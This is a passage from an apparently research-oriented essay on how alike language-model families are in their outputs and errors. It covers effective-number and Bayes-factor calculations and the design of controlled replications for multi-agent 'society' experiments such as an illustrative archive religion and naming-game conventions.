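Much of the similarity between models therefore comes from the prompt, since people who answer the same prompt score 0.657. The models score 0.093 higher. This gap appeared in 12 of the 13 languages and in 245 of the 253 pairs of models. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that often wrote nonsense outside English. In Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst, people's answers were more alike than the models'.

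The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and longer texts may score as more alike. Davey and colleagues checked for this when comparing a model with itself, and the gap remained, but they did not repeat the check when comparing different models. They also tested no closed models, so the 0.093 figure does not apply directly to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used standard creativity tests, which controlled the form of the answers more tightly. They compared seven models, each from a different developer, with 102 people. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers (1 minus their cosine similarity), so lower numbers mean more similar answers.

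| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

When Wenger and Kenett scored each participant alone, the models were about as original as the people, but as a group the models were much less varied. Counting only one-word answers to the first task, which removes differences in length and grammar, narrowed the gap but did not close it (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people). Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising them a $200 reward raised their distance on the first task to only 0.576.

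Wenger and Kenett also compared five Llama models with one another and found an average distance of 0.441. The average for the models from separate developers was 0.445, and the difference was not statistically significant. On this task, switching to another developer's model added hardly any more variety than switching to another version of Llama.

The same pattern extends to plots. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) measured how similar stories were as narratives, using human judgments and three automatic methods. Stories by ten models were more alike than stories by people on a Reddit writing forum. The most advanced models in particular tended towards a generic average plot.

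### Names that separate the families

Names are a partial exception to this similarity. Brzozowski and Chung asked the models to invent experts and found that Claude, Gemini and GPT had different favourite names and combined them differently. When asked for a pair of experts, Claude Sonnet 4 put Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together in 23% of its answers, and Gemini put Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova together in 37%. GPT favoured Elara Voss but didn't regularly pair that name with another.

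For names, the natural measure is the chance that two characters share one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues calculate it within a set of stories as

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of characters. In ordinary stories by their 20 models, it averaged 7.3%. To compare two families, A and B, one can instead calculate

Σ p_A(n) p_B(n)

where p_A(n) and p_B(n) are the shares of characters to whom each family gives the name n. This is the top of the PhyloLM formula, with names in place of tokens.

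Elena Vasquez appears in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and Aris Thorne in 93% of Gemini's. If each answer names one expert and Claude never uses Aris Thorne, two answers from Claude name the same expert at least 0.66² ≈ 44% of the time, and two from Gemini at least 0.93² ≈ 86%. An answer from Claude and one from Gemini name the same expert at most 0.66 × 0.07 ≈ 5% of the time. By this measure the two families barely overlap, although other models from the same developers wrote very similar metaphors.

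The measure also separates versions of one family. Claude used Elena Vasquez in 20 of 30 answers in Sonnet 4 but only two (6%) in Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 30% in Opus 4.5 and 10% in Opus 4.7. Each rate comes from only 30 prompts, so some of these changes could be chance, but the drop between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 is too large for that. An earlier favourite, Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 16% of Opus 4's answers and then faded. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline of Elena Vasquez to active suppression by Anthropic, but ordinary changes in the training data could have had the same effect.

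The lighthouse stories show both patterns. Hamilton and Mimno found that all four models shared the setting but used different names most often. The families are therefore partly separate, to a degree that depends on the kind of content, so no single measure of independence between Claude and Gemini applies to every experiment. If five societies all revere an archive, the models' habits when writing alone may already predict it. But if all five named their first keeper Elena Vasquez, those habits would predict the name for at most one or two of the families, and the agreement would need another explanation.

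### Why likeness does not identify its cause

Wenger told Duke University that the study began with a hunch that commercial models would be alike because they all train on the same internet. The results fit the hunch but do not test it, because Wenger and Kenett did not vary the models' training data. Distillation, similar post-training or the prompts themselves could also have produced the results. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but leave the question open.

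Separating causes requires changing one of them. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) did this for metaphors. They first measured how similar each model's answers to the same request were to one another after successive stages of post-training. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests after the first stage, in which models learn from example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning added little.

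They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors that showed the format of the answer. None of the 30 was about the five topics they later tested or used the images they expected. The model still favoured one image for four of the topics. Next, they added one metaphor for each topic. If it used the image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. If it compared the topic with food, it had no effect. For example, after one line about time being a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers. The sandwich metaphor had to be repeated five to seven times before the model adopted it.

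The favourites seem to come from pretraining, and a little fine-tuning brings them out. This is limited evidence that shared text is one cause of the river metaphors, because Fortier and colleagues studied how one model repeats itself, not why different families use the same image. They also found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text does not by itself predict whether it becomes the favourite. Their conclusion that fine-tuning cannot introduce a new favourite is too strong, given the sandwich. The evidence on the lighthouse stories points to the later stages of post-training, so metaphors and settings may have become uniform in different ways.

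Similar training methods do not always make models more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained three small judge models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief and the models were small, so this result does not rule out a larger effect at the leading companies.

### Predicting which models fail together

A measure of similarity would be more useful if it predicted dependence on new tasks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested two such measures on 38 models. They collected answers to the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much each pair of models differed, and checked whether pairs that differed more shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

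One measure was the difference in meaning, based on embeddings. The other used compression. Software compresses a text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. With C(x) for the compressed size of text x and C(xy) for that of both texts together, the distance is

NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers each compress to 400 bytes and together to 600, the distance between them is (600 − 400)/400 = 0.5. If they compress together to 760, the distance is 0.9. Two texts can also have a low distance just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not explain.

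They also compared shared mistakes against a better baseline than random guessing. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question attracted a particular wrong answer. This removes much of the effect of misleading options.

Pairs of models with a greater compression distance shared fewer mistakes. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' abilities and differences in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning had no clear relation to shared mistakes after controlling for ability (−0.019, interval −0.108 to 0.070). On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant, so even the most distant pairs did not fail independently.

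Tieman and Markou call their measure "inferred generative-process diversity", meaning differences in how models generate text. That name is too broad, since the measure uses only the order of characters in the output, and they acknowledge that it does not recover what happens inside a model. The effect is modest, and the study is observational. For agent societies, the failure of the embeddings is probably the more useful result. Two families whose stories differ in meaning may still make the same mistakes, so a score from one kind of task is a poor substitute for measuring the behaviour in question.

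### Matching the measure to the content

A researcher should therefore decide which part of a culture the claim is about and measure how similar the families are in that part. The studies above suggest measures for several kinds of content.

| Content | Measure | Studies that used it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Chance that two characters share a name | Mozo Quesada and colleagues; Brzozowski and Chung |
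| Themes and metaphors | Share of outputs with the theme, or similarity of meaning | Jiang and colleagues; Davey and colleagues |
| Plots of myths | Judgments of which stories are most alike | D K and Hatzel |
| False beliefs about the world | Agreement when both models are wrong | Kim and colleagues; *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* |
| Rulings on disputes | Correlation between verdicts on the same cases | Hossain and colleagues |
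| Chants and set phrases | Share of short character sequences in common | Davey and colleagues |

Embeddings of whole texts are the easiest measure to compute, but they could mislead in the archive case. A scripture written to worship the archive and one written to warn against it would share most of their vocabulary, so they might score as very similar. If the claim is that the agents revere the archive, readers who do not know which model wrote which text could rate the reverence in each one directly. If the claim is that the agents invented the same rule about who may edit the store, the comparison should cover only the rule, not the solemn prose around it.

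The next step is to apply the same measure to agents working alone, with several runs per family. If two runs of one family are much more alike than runs of two different families, as with the invented names, changing the family has introduced real variety. If the two levels of similarity are nearly equal, a fifth family may add little more information than a fifth run of the first. Converting these figures into an effective number of independent families requires a further calculation.

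## Calculating what each further family adds

Correlated results carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians have a short formula for the difference, which converts five related model families into an effective number of independent families. But the formula measures the precision of an average, and the archive religion raises a question about explanations. Answering it also requires comparing how well each explanation predicts the results.

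### The effective number of families

Suppose that n families each give a result, such as 1 if a theme appears and 0 if it does not. Each result has the same variance v, which measures how much it varies from one experiment to the next, and each pair of results has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, so

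Var(average) = [nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent results has a variance of v/m. The m that makes the two variances equal is the effective number:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for yes-or-no results, where v = p(1 − p) and p is the probability of a yes. Statisticians call the divisor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the design effect.

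If ρ is 0, n families count as n. If ρ is 1, they count as one. The mean correlation that Spiro found between the forecasting errors of GPT, Claude and Gemini was 0.771, so these three families count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) ≈ 1.18

Two more families with the same correlation would raise the number only to 1.22. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.30 here, however many families are added.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes equally correlated models in a way that shows where this ceiling comes from. Each model j has a hidden score

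Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j

where U is the same for every model and ξ_j is that model's own noise. Averaging over more models cancels the noise but leaves U untouched. U could be a common source, or anything else that affects all the models at once.

### Choosing the right correlation

It is easy to misapply the formula by using the correlation between models' votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on whether software packages involved cryptography. The number of yes votes per package had a variance of 1.17, whereas independent votes would give about 0.38. The design effect is therefore 3.1 and ρ is about 0.52, so the five models count as 1.6 independent ones. But some packages really do involve cryptography, and good models should agree about them, so five models that never made a mistake would have a ρ of 1 and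 count as one.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by comparing ratings only among items with the same correct answer. It applies the formula to repeated ratings by one model. For the most repetitive model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123, and more ratings could not raise it above 1.130.

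For agent societies, the equivalent precaution is to measure ρ on agents working alone, because they can agree only through their training or the set-up. If interaction produces archive religions, societies from different families will agree for that reason, and that agreement should not count against their independence.

The value of 0.771 is a poor guide to myths because it is probably too high even for forecasts, and because the similarity between two families depends on the kind of content. To estimate ρ for sacred archives, a researcher would have to give lone agents from each family many different prompts and record which answers contain the theme. One prompt is not enough, because if all five families respond with an archive, their results do not vary and the correlation is undefined.

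The effective number of judges measures independence, so it can rise without the group becoming more accurate. Hossain and colleagues calculated that GPT, Claude and Grok count as 1.41 independent judges. Six leading models, including three Gemini models, counted as 1.88, and adding five small open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. But the larger group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

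Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation rises when most judges make the same mistakes, but can fall when the mistakes are concentrated in a smaller group, even as the majority becomes less reliable. If three of the laboratory's five families learned the archive from one teacher and the other two did not, the average correlation might look moderate, but a three-to-two majority for the archive would reflect a single source.

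### How other fields count relatives

Anthropologists have argued about the same problem since the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor compared marriage and descent in about 350 cultures and took the associations he found as evidence that institutions shift from the mother's line to the father's as societies grow more complex. Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), objected that some of the cultures might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor. As *Parasites and politics* reports the objection, customs with a common source are duplicate copies of one original. The number of cultures with a custom is then a poor measure of how often the custom arose independently.

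Model families raise a problem much like Galton's, because distillation is a form of borrowing and shared pretraining text is a form of common descent. Galton's objection implies that researchers should count separate origins rather than separate groups. Anthropologists have tried to do this by choosing cultures that are distant from one another. But according to *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, studies that compare countries still usually treat each nation as a separate data point, although nations are not statistically independent.

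Some software engineers had proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. That works well only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, write 27 programs from a single specification for a missile-defence system. They ran every program on a million random test cases.

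The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. From the individual failure rates, one can calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same case if their failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Independence predicts roughly 126 such cases in a million, but there were 1,255, about ten times as many. The result was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

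About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. Programs can therefore fail together even when their programmers never communicated, just as a shared prompt could lead unrelated models to the same religion.

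The finding was controversial among supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. They had warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

Their test would be easy to adapt. Suppose lone agents from each of two families write about a sacred archive for 10% of a large set of prompts. If the families were independent, both would do so on about 1% of the prompts. If both do so on 6%, the families are not independent, whatever the reason.

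Climate scientists look for related models by comparing their output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied across space and time. The groups matched many known relationships. Models from the same institution were very similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component. A later analysis, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code with other models.

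Climate scientists have used published descriptions to trace the code of 167 climate models to 12 main families, and have proposed weights that reduce the influence of closely related models. PhyloLM does something similar for language models, but these have fewer public records, and nobody outside the companies could trace Claude and GPT from published descriptions.

### Bayes factors for the archive religion

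An effective number tells us how much information a set of results contains, but not which explanation the information supports. A Bayes factor does that. It compares how probable the same results are under two explanations:

Bayes factor = P(results | interaction) / P(results | inheritance)

A factor of 1 means the results are equally probable under both explanations. A factor of 4 means they are four times as probable under interaction, which multiplies the odds of interaction by four. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would then put the odds of interaction at four to one, or 80%.

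The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. If interaction is the cause, each family's society produces the archive religion with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If inheritance is the cause, a common source reached all the families with probability 0.6. Each family then produces the religion with probability 0.8 if the source reached them, or 0.05, by coincidence, if it did not.

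For one family, the probability of the religion under inheritance is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50

so the Bayes factor is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. For five families, it is

0.8⁵ / (0.6 × 0.8⁵ + 0.4 × 0.05⁵) ≈ 1.67

Four successful replications have raised the factor from 1.6 to 1.67. For someone who began at even odds, the probability of interaction rises from 61.5% after one family to 62.5% after five.

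A researcher who treated the five results as independent would instead raise 1.6 to the fifth power and get 10.5, which corresponds to a probability of 91%. This wrongly uses 0.5 for every family. Once the first family has produced the religion, a common source is much more likely, so under inheritance the second family's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 0.8ⁿ shows why further families add so little:

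Bayes factor for n families = 1 / [0.6 + 0.4 × (1/16)ⁿ]

The second term in the brackets is almost zero after two or three families, so the factor can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Five successes show that if inheritance is the cause, there must be a common source. But under the inheritance explanation, a common source already had a probability of 0.6, so the replications can rule out only the remaining 0.4.

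The ceiling depends heavily on the initial probability of the common source. If that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.6, one family gives a factor of 6.4 and five give a factor of 10.

| Assumption | One family | Two families | Five families | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common source has probability 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Common source has probability 0.1 | 6.40 | 9.66 | 10.0 | 10 |
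| Results wrongly treated as independent | 1.60 | 2.56 | 10.5 | none |

A cross-family replication is therefore stronger evidence when it involves content that the families are unlikely to have learned from the same place, such as an odd rule about who may edit the store on which days. Sacred archives are a poor candidate because so much fiction and model-written text is about keepers and libraries.

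The example also shows that the effective number of families depends on the question. Under inheritance, the results of any two families have a correlation of 0.54, so the formula for averages counts five families as 1.58 independent ones. For choosing between these two explanations, the five count as only 1.09, because their combined factor of 1.67 is about 1.6 to the power of 1.09. The other four families therefore add less than a tenth of an independent family to the first.

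### Evidence that would add more

Other kinds of evidence can change the odds much more than a sixth similar family. Suppose the laboratory finds a family known to lack the common source, and its society still produces the religion. This result has a probability of 0.8 under interaction and 0.05 under inheritance, so it multiplies the factor by 16.

Solo controls, in which agents get the same prompt and tools but no partner, are also informative. Suppose that if interaction is the cause, lone agents fail to produce the religion with probability 0.9. If inheritance is the cause, the five earlier successes mean that the source almost certainly exists, so lone agents should fail with probability only 0.2. If none of them produces the religion, the factor is multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The calculation counts all the solo controls as one result, because lone agents from several families would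 share the same source.

| Evidence added to the five-family result | Multiplies the factor by | New factor | Probability of interaction, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth family with the source, religion appears | 1.0 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| Solo controls, no religion | 4.5 | 7.5 | 88.2% |
| A family without the source, religion appears | 16 | 26.7 | 96.4% |
| Solo controls, religion appears | 0.125 | 0.21 | 17.2% |
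| A family without the source, no religion | 0.21 | 0.35 | 26.0% |

The last two rows matter as much as the others. Because both experiments could count against interaction, a favourable result from either is evidence for it. The laboratory could have learned hardly anything from a sixth similar family that produced the religion, because both explanations predicted that result.

The two experiments also test different rival explanations. If the theme came from training but appears only in conversation, lone agents would not produce it. Solo controls therefore cannot distinguish this explanation from interaction, but testing a family without the source can. If the prompt itself produces the religion, a family without the source would produce it too, so that result would not distinguish the prompt from interaction. Solo controls do test this explanation because they use the same prompt.

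### Partial overlap and other assumptions

In practice, nobody may know whether a common source reached a particular family. If the chance that it did is s, the probability of the religion in that family under inheritance is

0.8s + 0.05(1 − s)

The table shows what a successful sixth family would then add to the first five, assuming that the source reached all of those.

| Chance that the source reached the sixth family | Probability of the religion under inheritance | Multiplies the factor by |
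|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.725 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.425 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 6.4 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 16 |

If there is even a 10% chance that the source reached the family, the family's success multiplies the factor by 6.4 instead of 16. A family that probably has the source adds almost nothing, even if its developer says that most of its data are different.

The ceiling of 1.67 also holds only if the source reached every family. If it had an independent 90% chance of reaching each of the five, the five-family factor would be 2.7. At 50% it would be 39, and each further success would keep raising it. Partial overlap can therefore restore much of the value of replication, but only if the gaps are independent, and they may not be. Two developers that buy from the same data vendor will tend to both receive a source or both miss it.

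The most questionable number in the example may be the 0.8 for interaction. It assumes that conversation leads to this religion in particular, when agents could just as well have worshipped a river or the agent who spoke first. Suppose that interaction produces an archive religion with probability 0.4 in each family and other myths the rest of the time. Five archive religions then have a Bayes factor of

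0.4⁵ / (0.6 × 0.8⁵ + 0.4 × 0.05⁵) ≈ 0.05

The replication now favours inheritance by about 19 to 1. If interaction leaves the content of myths open, we should expect different societies to produce different myths, so close agreement between five families is evidence against that hypothesis.

The calculation also considers only two explanations, although the prompt or the judge might be responsible. If all five runs share such a cause, it predicts five successes just as well as a common source does, so it leads to the same kind of ceiling.

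### Does varied evidence have to be independent?

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the view that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than repeated evidence does. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it can fail. They asked whether two positive reports support a hypothesis more when they come from one instrument or from two independent ones. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

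In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 0.5. The effect being measured is present with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and a is also 0.2. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the hypothesis to 0.80, but two from different instruments raise it only to 0.77. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so the second report is a reason to trust the instrument. With r for the chance that an instrument is reliable, two instruments are better only if

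2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

An unreliable instrument in this model reports at random, whereas a language model that has absorbed a story about archives is biased. It will tend to keep producing archives, so repeated success is no reason to trust it. This result therefore doesn't imply that a laboratory should run Claude twice instead of adding GPT. If we keep the same numbers but assume that an unreliable instrument always gives a positive report, both pairs of reports are weak evidence, but two from different instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.59, compared with 0.54 for two from the same instrument.

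Claveau (2013) makes this objection in general form in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and finds that the thesis holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased, but sources that are only partly independent complicate the result. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes describe a model closer to how language models behave, in which a biased source sometimes gives a negative report and a reliable one sometimes errs. Their paper *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* reports that the thesis still fails in this model, but under considerably fewer conditions than in the earlier ones.

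Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that the debate puts too much weight on independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen and then powdered minerals, and they all moved. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and conditions, but each was useful because it eliminated a rival explanation. The other pollens ruled out a peculiarity of the first plant, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. The best remaining explanation was movement within the liquid itself.

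For Schupbach, then, a new result supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts it and a rival that has not yet been ruled out predicts the opposite. This is the best defence of cross-family replication. After one developer's model produces the first archive religion, a quirk of that developer could still explain it. A second developer's model can rule out that explanation by producing one too, even if the two models share most of their training text.

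Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that this account fits experiments like Brown's but doubts that it covers most cases in which scientific models agree. Climate or disease models can agree and still be wrong about the world. This objection does not affect the claim that interaction produces religions in agent societies, because the societies themselves are what is being studied. It would apply to conclusions drawn from them about how human religions began. Harris also points out that meeting Schupbach's conditions guarantees only that confidence should rise, and the increase may be negligible.

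We can calculate the increase for the archive religion by adding a quirk of the first developer as a third explanation, alongside interaction and a common source that reached every family. Suppose all three are equally likely after the first family succeeds. The second family produces the religion with probability 0.8 under interaction or a common source, and 0.05 under a quirk.

| Explanation | After one family | After two | After three |
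|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 33.3% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Common source | 33.3% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Quirk of the first developer | 33.3% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The second family is well worth testing because it nearly rules out the quirk and raises the probabilities of interaction and a common source by 15 percentage points each. A third family adds little, and no number of similar families can raise the probability of interaction above 50%.

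## Designing a replication that can tell the explanations apart

A laboratory that has seen the archive religion in five model families learns little from testing a sixth of the same kind. The next experiment should change something other than the developer. The procedure below starts with the easiest changes, which need only the models and prompts the laboratory already has. A family with separate sources is harder to find, and the result of testing it is difficult to interpret without the earlier controls.

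### Step 1: take away the partners

The solo controls should have the same prompt, tools and length of text as the society. If lone agents also start archive religions, the model and the set-up are enough to produce them.

Length matters because a longer text gives a theme more chances to appear. Suppose each message has a 2% chance of mentioning a sacred archive, whoever the agent is talking to. A lone agent that writes 10 messages will mention one at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%. If three agents write 100 messages each, the probability of at least one mention is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%. The society would seem to have created the theme, but the difference would come only from the number of messages. A fair comparison would pool the messages of three lone agents that write 100 each.

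Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model private instructions about how to divide a budget and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each agent answered a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. In the solo control, agents made the same number of calls to the model but wrote only private reflections. The table gives the average change in test scores, summed over five traits, for two budget problems.

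| Condition | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Private instructions only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Instructions and 30 rounds alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Instructions and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Writing alone reproduced about three-quarters of the increase of about 0.9, all of which would look like an effect of conversation without the middle row. The remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39), but with eight conversation runs and five solo runs per problem, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Zheng and colleagues have better evidence of interaction in the wording of the agents' beliefs, which became more alike within each group of agents that talked to one another but not when the agents wrote alone.

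Persistent files complicate the lone-agent control, because an agent that forgets everything each night and reads its old notes in the morning is a little like a succession of different agents. A laboratory should therefore run some lone agents with files that persist and others with files that are wiped every night. If the religion appears only when the files persist, it needs accumulated text but does not need other agents.

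A solo control can also miss an inherited theme that appears only with a conversational cue. A transcript of several AIs with free time looks like the opening of a story about machines, and a lone agent's log, which looks like technical documentation, lacks that cue.

A scripted partner supplies the cue without adding ideas. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which studied whether models can stay in character as people with different ADHD profiles, had the model answer nine fixed prompts in one condition and talk to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other, where Gemini played a neutral listener and asked follow-up questions. For the archive religion, the script could consist of lines such as "What have you been working on?" and must not mention memory, records or belief. If the religion appears anyway, conversation may have triggered it, but no other agent contributed to it. A script cannot answer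 questions, so the exchange may become odd enough to change the model's behaviour. A listening model avoids this problem but might introduce the theme itself.

A replication could also check whether the extra text needs to come from a partner at all. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which measures how communication makes agents' outputs more alike, includes a condition that replaces the other agents' messages with irrelevant Wikipedia text. An effect that persists in this condition does not depend on what the other agents say.

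The last control in this step shuffles messages between runs. Each agent receives messages that agents in other runs wrote at the same stage, so the style and subject match an ordinary run but no agent is replying to another. If every run has an archive religion, the shuffled messages will also contain it, so its appearance in the control would prove very little. Shuffling is more useful for details that differ from run to run. If agents in ordinary runs agree on a day for editing the archive, but agents that receive messages from runs with different days don't agree on one, the agreement depends on a shared conversation.

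Shuffling records can leave some of them in their old role. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), agents kept records about one another, and some agents held evidence that the others needed. The control reassigned the records to different agents, but of the 144 records learned about evidence holders, 47 were still assigned to an evidence holder, partly because each agent's record of itself stayed in place. A control that leaves a third of the relevant records in their old role will understate the effect of the other two-thirds. For the archive, the laboratory should check that no agent receives messages from its own run or from another run that chose the same rule.

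### Step 2: repeat the same society

One run per family cannot separate what is typical of a family from what happened in a particular conversation. With many runs per family, a researcher can divide the agreement between agents into parts. At the end of every run, each agent answers the same questions about its culture. The researcher then counts how often two agents give the same answer when they come from the same run, from different runs of one family, and from different families. If M stands for the rate of matching answers,

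M(same run) = M(different families) + [M(same family) − M(different families)] + [M(same run) − M(same family)]

where "same family" means different runs of one family. The first bracket measures what is peculiar to a family. The second measures what is peculiar to a run. The following counts are invented, and each is out of 100 pairs of agents.

| Question | Same run | Different runs, same family | Different families |
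|---|---|---|---|
| What is sacred? | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| What was the first keeper's name? | 95 | 60 | 5 |
| On which day may agents edit the archive? | 93 | 16 | 15 |

The editing day is the best evidence of interaction. Agents in the same run nearly always agree on it, while agents from different runs agree about as often as if they had picked a day at random (14%). Training cannot explain why one society chose Tuesday and another, with the same model and prompt, chose Friday. Both training and interaction affect the keeper's name, with family habits adding 55 points to agreement and the history of the run adding 35.

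The sacred archive varies little between families or between runs, so its cause must be something all the runs have in common. That could be a common source, the prompt, or interaction, if conversation between agents always produces the same result. Repeating the society more often would not separate these explanations, so the researcher has to rely on the controls in the other steps.

Even the clear case could arise without any interaction if the runs began with different files or the developer updated the model halfway through. A lone agent that picks a day and then reads its own notes will also be consistent, so the matches must be between different agents. Variation between runs doesn't show that the agents reasoned their way to a rule either, because one agent may have written "Tuesday" by chance and the others copied it. The rule would still be interactional content. *When Is Collective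 Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement in such populations reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or random sampling. Reading the transcripts can help, and *TerraLingua* reports that its researchers could trace differences between runs to specific innovations and forms of organisation.

The statistical analysis should also count each run as one observation, however many agents it contains. Zheng and colleagues calculated that treating eight agents in one population as independent could overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, which would make the eight agents equivalent to about four independent ones.

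### Naming conventions as a test

Arbitrary content makes this comparison easier, because training gives a model little reason to prefer one option. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reported the naming-game experiments that Barrie and Törnberg commented on. Each population had 24 agents. At every step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their own last five games, and the prompt did not mention a population. The software reordered the letters for each agent at every step, so agents could not coordinate by choosing the first one.

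Flint Ashery and colleagues used four models from only two families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran between 20 and 40 populations of each. With every model, populations settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all but Llama 2. Different populations of the same model settled on different letters, some more often than others, and the most common letters differed between models. The keeper's name in the invented table follows roughly the same pattern.

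Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether conventions came from preferences the agents already had by measuring what single agents chose in their first game, before they had any memory. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A and populations always settled on A, so that convention was inherited from the agents' existing preference. With a list of ten letters that did not include A, single agents of Llama 2 and Claude had no detectable preference, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. With only Q and M to choose from, none of the four models had a significant preference at first, but the populations of all four ended up favouring one letter.

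Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of first games, 48.7% of second games and 56.3% of third games. The bias came from how they reacted to mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

These reactions are properties of a single trained model, so researchers can measure them by giving a lone agent an invented history. An agent with an empty memory is not a fully matched solo control, because it can reveal a preference the model has from the start but not one that appears only after a few failures. The experiment is good evidence that interaction produced the agreement. The winning letter, however, depended on both interaction and lopsided reactions the model had acquired in training. In the base version of Llama 3.1, which has had no post-training, the bias appeared even earlier,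 by the second game.

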